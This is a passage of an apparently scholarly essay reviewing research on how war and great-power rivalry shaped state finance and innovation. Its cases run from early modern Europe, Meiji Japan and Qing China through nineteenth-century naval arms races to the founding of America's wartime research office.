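| How much money matters (λ) | Revenue, cohesive country | Revenue, divided country | Cohesive country's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 83 | – |
| 0.25 | 78 | 64 | 54% |
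| 0.8 | 103 | 80 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 117 | 88 | 79% |

When money hardly matters in war, the threat of war weakens both states, contrary to what Tilly's argument would suggest. When the importance of money rises to 0.8, the threat strengthens the cohesive state and weakens the divided one. At 1.0, both rulers raise more revenue than they would without the threat, but the cohesive state's lead grows from 20 to 33 percent. If the divided state also gets less fighting power for its money, its ruler may respond to still more expensive wars by cutting revenue, in effect giving up on military competition. Poland is the obvious example. Its government raised half as much revenue as England's in 1500 but only 5 percent as much by 1780, and its neighbours divided the country among themselves.

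Gennaioli and Voth tested the idea on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger lead in revenue didn't help it. After 1650 the richer side usually won, and it won more often when its lead was bigger. A larger population made no clear difference. Tax records also show the predicted divergence between divided and cohesive states. After 1650 a divided state had a one in three chance that its tax revenue would fall relative to wages from one half-century to the next, compared with one in eight for a cohesive state.

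The pattern is convincing, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Only 38 battles from before 1650 have the data that the main regression needs. The estimated effect of money is about 40 percent larger in the later period, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. The tax regressions use only 53 observations, and λ takes only one value per period for all of Europe, the same weakness as in Milner and Solstad's yearly index. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit the theory, not proving causation.

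Their example of China's Warring States period (475–221 BC) is also doubtful. They list it among the times when frequent war did not produce strong central states, but the kingdom of Qin introduced conscription, household registration and appointed officials during those wars, and then conquered the other kingdoms. That looks like Tilly's process long before gunpowder, though it could still fit the model if resources already decided wars in ancient China.

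### England after 1688

England went further than any other large state. Between 1500 and 1780 its tax revenue per person rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days of an urban worker's wages, while the Ottoman figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Much of the change in how England paid for war came after 1688, when the Dutch ruler William of Orange took the throne and brought the country into a long war with France.

Parliament had often refused money to earlier kings because it did not trust them. It now met every year, voted taxes for the war, checked how the government spent the money, and set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on loans. In 1694 a group of investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8 percent in return for the charter of the Bank of England. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697. Lenders nevertheless became more willing to lend, and by the 1730s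 the government could borrow at around 3 percent.

A tax that raises £1 million a year covers the interest on £12.5 million of debt at 8 percent, or £33 million at 3 percent. The fall in interest rates therefore helped fund the navy as much as a very large tax rise would have, without the risk of revolt. This helps explain how Britain could match France, which had more than twice as many people.

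The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast credited this to the constitutional settlement of 1688–89, which made it hard for a king to default. Gennaioli and Voth's model suggests that the constitution and the war worked together. A ruler who gives taxpayers some control over revenue meets less resistance, and he has more reason to give them that control when he badly needs money.

War with France doesn't explain all of England's tax reform. Parliament introduced the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, in 1643 to pay for a civil war. The crown stopped using tax farmers, private contractors who paid a fixed sum for the right to collect a tax, for customs in 1671 and for the excise in 1683. William's government therefore inherited the beginnings of a professional tax service. France fought the same wars but kept its tax farmers and its many exemptions until the Revolution of 1789. Rivalry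 put pressure on both governments, but it doesn't explain why England reformed so much more thoroughly.

It is also unclear whether strong public finance made Britain more inventive. In the model, centralisation raises output by assumption, because merchants no longer pay overlapping local taxes, and the data measure revenue and battles, not inventions. Heavy public borrowing could also restrict private credit. Peter Temin and Voth found in the ledgers of Hoare's Bank, a private London bank, that it lent less to private customers when the government was borrowing for war.

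### Many states and the escape from censors

Tilly focuses on what war did inside each state. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), and the historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), are more interested in the number of states. After the fall of Rome, no government again ruled most of Europe for long. They argue that this division protected new ideas even when every ruler was intolerant.

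Mokyr argues that a censor in one European country could make a writer's life miserable but could not suppress a book everywhere, and that rulers who knew this had less reason to try. After the Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish, a printer in Leiden brought out his last great book in 1638. René Descartes did most of his work in the Dutch Republic, and John Locke fled there in 1683. Mokyr adds that the benefits of political division depended on a shared community of scholars, who wrote to each other across Europe and read the same books, at first mostly in Latin. Without this community, division into small states would have left each writer with a small audience and little criticism.

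Scheidel applies similar reasoning to rulers' decisions. A single bad decision could stop an activity throughout an empire, whereas in Europe it only moved the activity elsewhere. The king of Portugal turned Christopher Columbus down, but the Spanish monarchs paid for his voyage. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean expeditions in the 1430s, its admirals had no other Chinese ruler to approach.

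The argument about censorship depends very little on military rivalry. An exile needs a government that will not enforce another government's ban, even if the two are not enemies. Dutch cities belonged to one republic and did not fight each other, yet some let printers publish what others forbade. Hostility could help exiles, since a Protestant prince might enjoy sheltering an author whom a Catholic enemy had banned, but war also closed roads and interrupted the post.

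Some kind of competition is needed to keep rulers from stopping change, but it doesn't have to be military. A king may lose his throne if he bans a better cannon, but if he drives out skilled workers he loses their taxes and trade even if nobody attacks him. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants left France, many of them skilled craftsmen. The economist Erik Hornung found that, more than a century later, Prussian textile workshops were more productive in towns where more of these refugees had settled. Prussia gained because it was a separate state with different rules, and would have gained even if it had never fought France.

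Division into many states can't be enough to produce invention, because eighteenth-century India had plenty of states and little invention. Europe is also a single case, so historians can't easily separate the effects of its division from those of its universities, religion or trade. But if Mokyr is even partly right, some of the benefits that people attribute to great-power rivalry came simply from Europe having many independent governments.

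### Japan and China face the West

In the mid-nineteenth century, Western navies forced China and Japan to open their ports, give up control of their tariffs and exempt foreigners from local law. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2017) examines why similar threats led to such different reforms in the two countries.

China looked better prepared than Japan because it had a central bureaucracy and chose its officials by examination. In Japan the shogun, the most powerful lord, directly ruled only 15 percent of the country. About 260 other lords had their own soldiers, taxes and laws, and many issued their own money. The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships in 1853. In the following decade British ships bombarded the capital of one domain, Satsuma, and ships from four Western powers bombarded another, Choshu. In 1868 these two domains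 and their allies overthrew the shogun in the name of the Meiji emperor. Although they had campaigned against foreigners, they copied them after taking power.

China's Self-Strengthening Movement began in 1861, after a defeat by Britain and France and during the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed tens of millions of people.

| | Japan after 1868 | China, 1861–1895 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Compulsory education for the whole country | Foreign-language schools in three cities, and military and naval academies; officials still sat classical examinations |
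| Public finance | A new national currency and a national land tax | No comparable reform; provinces kept much of the control over revenue that they had gained during the rebellion |
| Industry | A state-led national railway network, and new land-ownership rules | Arsenals, shipyards, mines, steel mills, and some telegraph, cotton and steamship companies |
| Army | Conscription, and an end to samurai privileges | Western weapons, often for armies that provincial officials had raised |

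Chinese reformers mostly bought or built Western equipment, while Japan changed the institutions that paid for equipment and trained people to use it. The shipyard at Fuzhou, one of the reform movement's main achievements, depended on improvised local funding. China's first working railway was only 14.5 kilometres long, and its new owners tore it down in 1877 amid local unrest. In 1895 Japan defeated China at sea and on land.

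Japan's reformers also faced popular opposition, so it does not explain the contrast with China. Peasants rose against the land tax, the schools and conscription in 1873–74, some because of a rumour that the government was draining people's blood and sending it to foreigners along the telegraph lines. Samurai rebelled as well, most seriously in 1877, and the government crushed all of these revolts. Chinese leaders were more divided about whether to reform at all, and conservative officials called the reformers traitors.

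Koyama and colleagues trace this difference to each country's size and the direction of the threats it faced. China had long faced one main danger, from the northern steppe. It now faced Russia by land and Western navies by sea, and in 1874 its senior officials argued openly over which frontier to defend first. Koyama and colleagues model a country as a line with an enemy at each end, where a government's strength fades with distance from its base. Suppose each border needs a strength of 10, strength falls by 1 per unit of distance, and a base costs 100 plus the square of its strength.

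| Length of the country | Cost of one central base | Cost of two regional bases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 244 | 400 |
| 20 | 500 | 400 |

In the short country, a central base of strength 12 can defend both borders, so one shared government is cheaper than two. In the long country, a central base would need a strength of 20, so two regional governments are cheaper. The same pair of threats pushes a small country to unite and a large one to hand power to its provinces. Strong provinces can build schools and roads but are bad at coordinating defence, so a large country can't easily do both at once.

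The model fits the two cases, but this is expected because it was built to explain them. It assumes that a central government has only one base, while real governments can have several. In the 1870s the Qing court paid for both a campaign in central Asia and a new coastal fleet. A comparison with other countries is also needed to separate the effects of China's size from those of the Taiping rebellion, which had emptied the treasury and given the provinces their armies.

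Gennaioli and Voth's theory makes no clear prediction here, because the result depends on how one measures division. By surface area and ethnic variety, Japan was much more cohesive and should have responded more strongly. But their preferred measure is the number of earlier states on a country's territory, and by a similar count Japan, with its 260 domains, looks extremely divided.

Translation helped create Japanese industry, alongside schools and taxes. The Meiji government had a vast amount of Western technical knowledge translated into Japanese, which Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) use as a natural experiment. Japan's comparative advantage shifted towards the industries that could use this knowledge, but only after the government had made it available. The same shift happened in other places with technical literature in a language that people could read, and did not happen elsewhere.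 This is strong evidence that a reform sped up diffusion, but weaker evidence that rivalry did. The Meiji government paid the translators because it feared the West, but a peaceful government could have paid them too.

Military spending may have helped civilian industry more directly. *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters* (2025) suggests that spillovers from defence investment in Meiji Japan and imperial Russia may have been large enough to start the move to a modern economy. If so, the problem in China was how little else changed around its arsenals, and building them was not a mistake in itself.

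Defeat by Japan finally persuaded the Qing court to attempt sweeping institutional reform. From 1901 it announced reforms of government, schools and the army much like Japan's, and in 1905 it abolished the classical examinations. These reforms helped to destroy the Qing state. In 1911 soldiers of the reformed army mutinied at Wuchang, province after province declared independence, and the dynasty fell within months.

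### Creative insecurity

Taylor generalizes from comparisons like this one in his theory of creative insecurity, in which governments back new technology when they fear foreign enemies more than trouble at home. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), he argues that this balance of fears is a deeper cause of innovation than patent law, research subsidies or any other policy, because politics determines which policies a country adopts and whether they work.

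Taylor (2018), in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, starts by showing that the usual explanations for innovation fail. He lists twenty countries that had been strong democracies for at least thirty years by 2014, from Botswana and India to Australia and Norway, and none was a leading innovator. Security gives a government a more pressing motive to innovate. A country in danger needs weapons, fuel and food. It can learn to make the weapons itself, or it can export advanced goods and buy what it needs abroad, and both require technology.

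He measures innovation by patents per person, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cite often. He scores each country's threats from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Strikes, economic inequality, a recent civil war or a military dictatorship hostile to science lower the score, while a recent history of foreign conflict and heavy dependence on imported food and energy raise it. Across 34 countries between 1970 and 2010, those with higher scores tended to innovate more. Taiwan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Finland, his rapid innovators, fit this pattern best. Mexico, with few foreign enemies and many internal conflicts, is his example of the reverse.

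Some of the things the score measures could affect innovation even without a threat. Rich industrial countries often import a lot of energy because they have factories to run, and a civil war disrupts laboratories whatever threats the government fears. A country could therefore have both a high score and many patents for reasons unrelated to security. Meiji Japan raises a different difficulty. It had a civil war in 1868 and repeated revolts over the next nine years, so its domestic tensions were severe by Taylor's criteria, yet it reformed most in those years. Perhaps reform depends on whether the government can win its domestic fights, which the score does not measure.

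Mark Robbins, then a doctoral student, made a broader attack in *Security and Insecurity* (Queen's Policy Review, 2018). He argues that Turkey innovated little despite strong external threats and a united society, and he cites North Korea, Iran and Libya as other exceptions. Turkey is a weaker counterexample than he suggests, since it had three military coups between 1960 and 1980 and then a long Kurdish insurgency. The United States is a better one, because it is the world's most powerful country and has an ocean on either side, so it is hard to see it as threatened. Taylor points to its more than 150 militarised disputes between 1970 and 2012, but Robbins replies that such disputes may be a result of innovation rather than a cause, since inventive and well-run countries may use their strength abroad.

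Robbins also objects that governments that reformed out of fear should have left records of it, and that Taylor produces none. Japan's government did leave such records in the 1870s, so fear led to reform in at least one case. But Robbins adds that frightened governments often choose protectionism and favours for well-connected firms, which fairly describes many other governments. The theory of creative insecurity needs a way to predict which response a government will choose.

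Alliances are a rival explanation for Taylor's best cases. According to Georgia Tech's summary of *Innovation and Alliances*, Taylor and Jon Schmid find that countries with security ties to the United States also tend to innovate more. Taiwan, South Korea, Israel and Japan all faced dangerous neighbours, but they also had American support, and their students and companies had access to American universities, customers and technology. North Korea fought in the same war as South Korea and faced it across the same border, but had none of that access.

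## Industrial leadership and arms races in peacetime, 1780 to 1914

The United States fits the theory of creative insecurity even worse in the nineteenth century than it does today. It had no strong neighbour, and from 1861 to 1865 it fought a civil war. Yet by 1914 it had overtaken Britain as the leading industrial economy. Britain did face a dangerous enemy during its industrial revolution, but so did France, which fell behind. These two surges of civilian technology may have determined which states could be great powers, rather than resulting from rivalry between them.

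### Two theories of industrial leadership

Most political scientists who study industrial leadership use leading-sector theory. In any period, a few new industries grow much faster than the rest, such as cotton around 1800, or steel, chemicals and electricity around 1900. According to the theory, the country that makes the main inventions in these industries earns monopoly profits until foreigners learn to copy them, and the profits make it rich and then powerful. The best evidence for this is William Thompson's finding that the growth of leading economies moved with their output in leading sectors, but the correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

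Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology, even one invented abroad. Besides being widely used, such a technology, as he defines it, keeps improving for a long time and becomes more valuable as people invent other things to go with it. He later expanded the thesis into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

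| | Leading sectors | Diffusion of a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| When the leader gains most | Soon after the invention, before rivals copy it | Decades later |
| What the leader does better | Inventing, and keeping inventions at home | Putting the technology to use |
| Where growth occurs | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| What institutions it needs | Elite research and close control of secrets | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers |

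Ding takes it as given that technology drove Britain's rise and asks how it did so. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that he was not offering a complete explanation of the rise.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Cotton, the standard example of a leading sector, does not fit the timing of Britain's industrial growth well. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of Ding's book, British productivity and industrial output rose sharply only some decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding argues that cotton peaked too early to explain Britain's lead, while the steam engine and the factory system spread too late. He instead credits the skill of shaping iron into machines, which British firms in many industries took up in the early nineteenth century.

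Britain's attempts to keep its technology secret are good evidence against the leading-sector theory. From 1780 to 1825 it banned the export of most machinery and tried to stop skilled craftsmen from leaving. Smugglers took machines abroad in pieces, and craftsmen emigrated anyway, some of them to enemy countries in wartime. If Britain's lead had depended on a monopoly of inventions, it should have shrunk quickly. French firms could buy or copy an impressive machine, but they had trouble installing, adjusting and repairing hundreds of ordinary ones. This took practical knowledge that people learned in workshops and could not get from drawings.

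Britain had more people with mechanical skill. By 1850 it had about 700 mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working men and belonged to a network of 1,020 technical and scientific associations with some 200,000 members. France had better universities and the best engineering school in Europe, the École Polytechnique, but until the mid-1830s only a third of the school's graduates went into private business. Of 498 British applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 329 had not attended university. The average British worker wasn't especially well educated either, so Britain's advantage was specifically in mechanical skill.

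The timing weakens this argument. Most of the institutes date from the 1820s or later, when Britain was already ahead, so they may have been a result of industrialisation as much as a cause. Ding cites research that traces British skill to a flexible system of apprenticeship in the eighteenth century. That would solve the timing problem, but it would also mean that Britain was lucky to have an old institution that suited the new technology and did not adapt to it. France had a practical tradition too. By the 1860s, graduates of its middle-level technical schools made up about 40 percent of its trained engineers and technicians, including nearly all the mechanical engineers.

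Britain and France were at war for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, so this period also tests how rivalry affects innovation. In 1805 the British government's demand for war materials accounted for 17 percent of the country's iron output. John Wilkinson's cannon-boring machine of the 1770s also led to the accurate cylinders that James Watt needed for his steam engine. But the wars took workers from civilian industry, stopped building projects and cut off foreign customers. The historian Charles Hyde concluded that total demand for iron might have been higher in peacetime.

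The Royal Navy's dockyard at Portsmouth is a partial exception to Ding's claim that the wars produced no other major breakthrough for civilian industry. By 1808 it had a line of special-purpose machines, built by Henry Maudslay, that made some 130,000 pulley blocks a year. Ten unskilled men could do work that had taken 110 craftsmen. Several of the leading toolmakers of the next generation trained in Maudslay's workshop. However, for decades few other manufacturers copied the Portsmouth line.

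The wars could help explain why Britain pulled ahead of France, although Ding also argues that they cannot, because both countries fought in them. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, the same threat can strengthen a cohesive state and weaken a divided one, and a blockade does not affect both sides equally. The economist Réka Juhász used the blockade, which kept British yarn out of northern France better than out of the south, as a natural experiment. Mechanised spinning grew more in the better-protected areas. So the war spread British technology in part of France, but the comparison between regions can't show whether France as a whole gained.

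### The United States overtakes Britain, 1870 to 1914

By 1913 Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities and company laboratories led the world in chemistry. But it did not become the most productive economy, contrary to the leading-sector theory, as these figures for labour productivity show (Britain = 100 in each year).

| Country | 1871 | 1891 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
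| United States | 89.8 | 94.1 | 117.7 |
| Germany | 59.5 | 60.5 | 75.5 |

Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. American manufacturers arranged them in sequence, each doing one operation, to produce large numbers of nearly identical parts. This "American system" had begun to develop by the 1830s and 1840s and later spread through most branches of manufacturing. American machine tools weren't the most advanced in the world, but more American firms used them. Electricity, the usual example of a general-purpose technology, came too late to explain the American lead, since American factories didn't get most of their power from electric motors until around 1919.

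The skills came from technical high schools, university engineering courses and professional associations, which also set common standards for parts and materials. Chemistry is a useful test of the theory because Germany was ahead of the United States in the science. American universities created chemical engineering, a discipline that broke every chemical process into common steps such as drying, filtering and distilling. An engineer who had learned these steps in the dye industry could use them in oil refining or food production. German companies kept chemists and mechanical engineers apart, and German universities did not teach chemical engineering as a separate subject until after the Second World War. Most of the American benefits came after 1914, though, so they support the theory but don't explain how the United States overtook Britain.

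Whether the United States had overtaken Britain is less clear than the table suggests. In output per unit of labour and capital together, the United States was at about 90 percent of the British level around 1910. It was nearly 10 percent ahead by 1920, after a world war that had hurt Britain far more. Ding acknowledges this and points out that the figures for capital are poor. But a country can have high output per worker simply because each worker has more machinery, land and coal, and the United States had plenty of all three.

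The economist Stephen Broadberry, whose labour figures Ding uses, found that American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and that the ratio hardly changed before 1914. The United States overtook Britain mainly because people left farming and because its services improved. Machine tools could have contributed to both changes by making cheap typewriters for offices and harvesters for farms. But if they were the main cause, the gap in manufacturing should have widened.

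### Criticisms and replies

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a journal roundtable, contains four reviews of the book and Ding's replies. All the reviewers accept that scholars have paid too much attention to the invention of technology and too little to its use.

Drezner, a political scientist whose own work used the leading-sector theory, objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have started to identify such technologies by counting how many fields use their vocabulary in patents. The objection seems strongest for Britain, where most economists would have named steam. Ding's choice of iron machinery fits the date of Britain's rise partly because he knows the date. A count of patents from around 1800 could show whether iron machinery already stood out.

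Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics", because new technology hurts some people, who resist it, and Ding says little about how some countries overcome that resistance. In reply, Ding suggests that decentralised countries may adapt their training faster. He adds that broad training is at a political disadvantage because its benefits are spread thinly over many industries, whereas a subsidy for one industry benefits a few, who will lobby for it. This fits well with Milner and Solstad's model, in which lobbies determine how far a government supports a technology. It also allows rivalry a role, since a foreign threat could lead a government to fund the training.

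Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which training institutions work before the outcome is known. Ding answers that the institutions' form changes, from evening lectures to university degrees, while their function stays the same. That is reasonable, but it risks counting whatever the winning country had as the right institution. Between the world wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per person than the United States but made less use of them. Ding attributes this to weak links between British colleges and industry. He may well be right, but the number of engineers is then not enough to predict which country will lead.

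David Kang argues that size matters more than technology. He is writing about modern Japan and China, but his point applies even better to the United States before 1914. Between 1870 and 1913, American output grew by a factor of 5.3 and British output by a factor of 2.2. The American population grew by a factor of about 2.4, while the British population grew by less than half, so faster American population growth accounts for more than half of the change in the relative size of the two economies. Ding replies that a great power needs both size and efficiency, and that his theory is about efficiency.

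A country can also gain military power without becoming much more productive. German chemists learned to make ammonia from air just before the First World War. The new industry did little to raise Germany's average output, but without the ammonia Germany would probably have run short of explosives under the British blockade.

Neither theory gives rivalry much of a role in either surge. Technology's effect on rivalry is easier to see. Germany's industrial growth paid for the army and navy that alarmed Britain, and the United States was the world's largest economy before it built a first-rate navy in the 1890s.

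### Muskets with interchangeable parts

The American system is still the best case for a military origin of a major civilian technology. The idea of interchangeable parts came from France, where army reformers in the 1780s wanted gun parts that would fit any gun of the same model, so that soldiers could repair weapons in the field. Thomas Jefferson saw a demonstration in Paris in 1785. After the War of 1812 against Britain, the US Army's Ordnance Department made uniform parts a long-term goal. John Hall achieved this for a rifle at the Harpers Ferry armoury in the 1820s, and the Springfield armoury did so for large numbers of muskets in the 1840s.

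The method required expensive gauges and machines, and for years the guns cost no less than hand-fitted ones, so a private gunmaker would have had little reason to persist with it. The army accepted the expense because it valued easy repair more than a low price, and it paid for the equipment.

Mechanics then took the methods into other industries. Francis Pratt and Amos Whitney, who had both worked at Samuel Colt's revolver factory, founded a company that sold machine tools to all kinds of manufacturers. Henry Leland worked at the Springfield armoury during the Civil War and later built Cadillac cars with interchangeable parts. In the 1850s Britain sent engineers to study the American armouries and bought their machines for its own rifle factory at Enfield.

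Ding plays down the importance of the armouries, drawing on work by historians. Donald Hoke studied clocks, watches, axes and typewriters, and found that public money wasn't vital to any of them. David Hounshell judged that the makers of sewing machines and similar goods owed more to the clock industry than to firearms. Clockmakers had shown that large-scale production could cut prices and create a mass market, something armouries had no need to do. Small arms also contributed less than 0.3 percent of the value that American industry added between 1850 and 1940.

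The last figure is weak evidence, because a tiny industry can have large spillovers. Hounshell himself also writes that the later industries borrowed the production techniques of small arms. Most likely, clockmakers discovered the market, while armouries developed much of the precision metalworking. Early clocks had wooden works, which did not need to be nearly as accurate as the lock of a gun. Still, precision wasn't essential to commercial success. Singer outsold all other sewing machine makers for years while its workers filed parts to fit by hand.

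Without the armouries, the American system of manufacturing would probably have come later and perhaps in a cruder form. It is more doubtful that this was a benefit of rivalry, because sustained government buying explains the system better than fear does. War with Britain revealed the problem, but the army did most of the work of solving it in the thirty years after 1815, when no great power seriously threatened the United States.

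### Buying research without fighting

In the early modern version of Hoffman's model, rulers improve weapons by using them in wars against each other. After 1815 western European states fought much less. Wars within western Europe, which often overlapped before 1815, totaled 115 years per century for 1650–1815 and 26 for 1816–1913, counting overlapping wars separately. Military deaths fell from about 41,000 a year to 9,000. But weapons kept improving. An infantryman's gun became 1.6 percent more lethal each year between 1750 and 1903, by an index that combines features such as range and rate of fire. For field artillery, lethality per gunner rose by 4.4 to 5.1 percent a year between 1765 and 1898.

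Hoffman devotes a chapter of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* to this puzzle. Kings had fought for glory and religion, which they could not share, but nineteenth-century statesmen mostly wanted things they could divide. War had also become riskier for rulers, who could now lose their thrones if defeated. In Hoffman's extended model, the two sides arm and then negotiate.

Take two evenly matched rulers, a prize worth 100 and a war that would destroy a fifth of it. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, which is worth 40 to him. If they split the prize, each gets 50. They therefore prefer to settle, but neither can disarm, because the size of his share depends on his strength. Together they mobilise

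$$Z=\frac{dP}{c_1+c_2}$$

where *d*, the only new term, is the share of the prize that would survive a war. Tax reform, nationalism and conscription reduced the rulers' unit costs, *c*₁ and *c*₂, so spending could rise even in peacetime. Hoffman estimates that the military spending of the European great powers grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1816 and 1913, or about fivefold in all.

Better weapons now come from research. Each attempt at an improvement lands at random somewhere between zero and a limit *a*, which depends on what people know about science and engineering. The best of *n* attempts can be expected to reach

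$$a\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

It is unclear what share of a peacetime budget funds attempts. France spent only about 6 percent of its defence budget on new ships, arms and equipment between 1820 and 1864, and the table uses that share for the armed peace. The other numbers are made up for illustration.

| Situation | Resources mobilised | Attempts | Limit set by knowledge | Expected best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
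| War, unit costs of 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 98 |
| Armed peace, unit costs of 1 | 40 | 2.4 | 100 | 71 |
| Armed peace, unit costs of 0.5 | 80 | 4.8 | 100 | 83 |
| The same, with twice the knowledge | 80 | 4.8 | 200 | 166 |

Doubling the money raises the result from 71 to 83, while doubling the knowledge doubles it. Money would matter more if there were fewer attempts to begin with, but Hoffman also thinks new knowledge was critical, and much of it came from civilian engineers. If so, the industrial revolution contributed more to the arms race than it gained from it.

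### Ironclads

In the 1840s the French navy added steam warships, and British leaders began to fear an invasion. Both navies soon adopted the screw propeller, which was harder for an enemy to hit than paddle wheels. In 1845 the British tied a screw steamer, HMS *Rattler*, to a paddle steamer, HMS *Alecto*, and had them pull in opposite directions. The *Rattler* won easily. This was military research in peacetime, as the model predicts, but the navy was testing a civilian invention. Private inventors had built a seagoing screw steamer by 1838, and Isambard Kingdom Brunel had already chosen a screw for his iron passenger ship, the *Great Britain*.

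Armour owed more to war. In 1853 Russian explosive shells destroyed a wooden Turkish squadron at Sinope, and two years later French armoured batteries withstood Russian fire at Kinburn. In 1858 France ordered the first seagoing ironclad, *Gloire*, which had iron plates about 12 centimetres thick on a wooden hull. Britain ordered the iron-hulled HMS *Warrior* in 1859 and had her in service by 1861. She cost about £377,000, roughly twice as much as a wooden battleship. The French ironclads could do little more than attack dockyards, but the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, used the fear of invasion to raise taxes for forts, ships and better guns.

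Britain and France thus replaced the wooden battleship within a few years without fighting each other. Their rivalry clearly sped up the change, but they had learned much of what they needed in wartime, as allies against Russia in the Crimean War.

Navies had adopted iron hulls, like propellers, from merchant shipping. Cheap steel is the best candidate for a benefit that passed from military to civilian use. By his own account, Henry Bessemer began looking for a stronger metal during the Crimean War, after a French officer doubted that existing cannon could fire the heavy shell Bessemer had invented. He announced his process in 1856, and its largest early use was in railway rails. But William Kelly was working on a similar process in Kentucky to make ordinary iron more cheaply, and open-hearth furnaces, which used a different method, were producing steel by the mid-1860s. Without the war,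 cheap steel would probably have been delayed by only a few years.

### Dreadnoughts

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a battle fleet that could threaten Britain's. Britain laid down HMS *Dreadnought* in 1905 and completed it in 1906 for about £1.8 million. It had ten heavy guns and was faster than any other battleship. It made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to start again on more equal terms. Germany laid down its first ships of the new type in 1907 and soon planned four large ships a year. In 1909 Britain ordered eight. The British naval budget grew from a little over £30 million in 1907–08 to nearly £50 million in 1913–14, or about 2 percent of national income. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17.

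Public finance probably mattered more than invention, much as it had two centuries earlier. To pay for battleships and old-age pensions, the British government proposed higher taxes on land and large incomes in 1909. The House of Lords rejected the budget, and in 1911 it lost most of its power to block laws. In Germany, conservatives in parliament defeated an inheritance tax in 1909, and the central government kept relying on borrowing and taxes on consumption. By 1912 the German government was giving priority to the army. The naval race helped to change British institutions, although the pensions would have needed money in any case.

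The *Dreadnought*'s most important new machinery, the steam turbine, had civilian origins. Charles Parsons invented his turbine in 1884 to generate electricity, and a passenger steamer was using turbines by 1901. Navies were more useful as early customers than as inventors. In 1900 the Royal Navy ordered 32 radio sets from Guglielmo Marconi's company, which had very few other buyers. The German inventor Hermann Anschütz-Kaempfe designed a gyrocompass because he wanted to reach the North Pole by submarine, where a magnetic compass would be useless. The German navy bought it from 1908, and merchant ships adopted gyrocompasses later. These benefits were small for such a large programme, and most of the money went on hulls, armour and guns that had no civilian use.

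Hoffman's model explains why both countries spent so much without fighting, but not why they went to war in 1914. In the model, both sides always do better by settling than by fighting, and Hoffman can say only that other obstacles may prevent a settlement.

### Military spending and the world's fairs

Famous ships are a biased sample, so a broader count of inventions is useful. *Military Spending and Innovation* (Danzer, Danzer and Feuerbaum, 2023) uses the catalogues of the world's fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. It classifies more than 14,000 exhibits from 16 European countries and compares them with each country's military spending.

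Countries that spent more on their armed forces exhibited a different mix of inventions, but not more of them. When military spending was higher by 1 percent of national income, an exhibit was 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in food processing, which made up about 7 percent of exhibits on average. The link with machinery, the category that included weapons, was weaker and less reliable.

Armies bought many of their guns from a few international centres, such as Birmingham and Liège, but got most of their food at home. Hunger and disease killed more soldiers than battle did, and the new mass armies needed food that would keep. A French prize of 1795 led to canning, and another, under Napoleon III, led to margarine in 1869. The Prussian army bought the recipe for a dried pea soup and fed it to its troops in the war of 1870–71. In these cases, private inventors responded to government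 prizes and contracts, and governments did almost no research of their own.

Danzer and colleagues found a correlation and say they can't show cause. Countries with strong food industries might have found it easier to feed large armies, for example. The result for total invention is less certain than the one for food, because it is based on only 16 countries at two fairs, and so small a sample could miss a moderate effect. Within those limits, the evidence from the fairs suggests that military demand in the nineteenth century changed what Europeans invented more than how much they invented.

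## American research in the Second World War and its effects to 1970

Before 1914, European governments bought inventions and offered prizes for them but did little research of their own. The United States was much the same in 1939. The federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics did not want public money because they feared losing their independence. The war changed this within two years. It also left unusually good records, so economists can test what the American research effort did and how long its effects lasted.

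### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

On 12 June 1940, with France close to defeat, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that civilian scientists be put to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved a committee of eight to organise them. A year later he expanded the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and paid for development as well as research. The OSRD spent $536 million in total, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices.

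The committee had no laboratories and decided to pay companies and universities to do the work, a radical step at the time. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by the economists Gross and Sampat (2022), describes how the system worked. Ideas came from OSRD's own specialist divisions, the armed forces or Allied governments. A division drew up a plan with possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. He later wrote that most worthwhile programmes began at low levels, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals and panels of outside researchers graded them, an early large-scale use of peer review.

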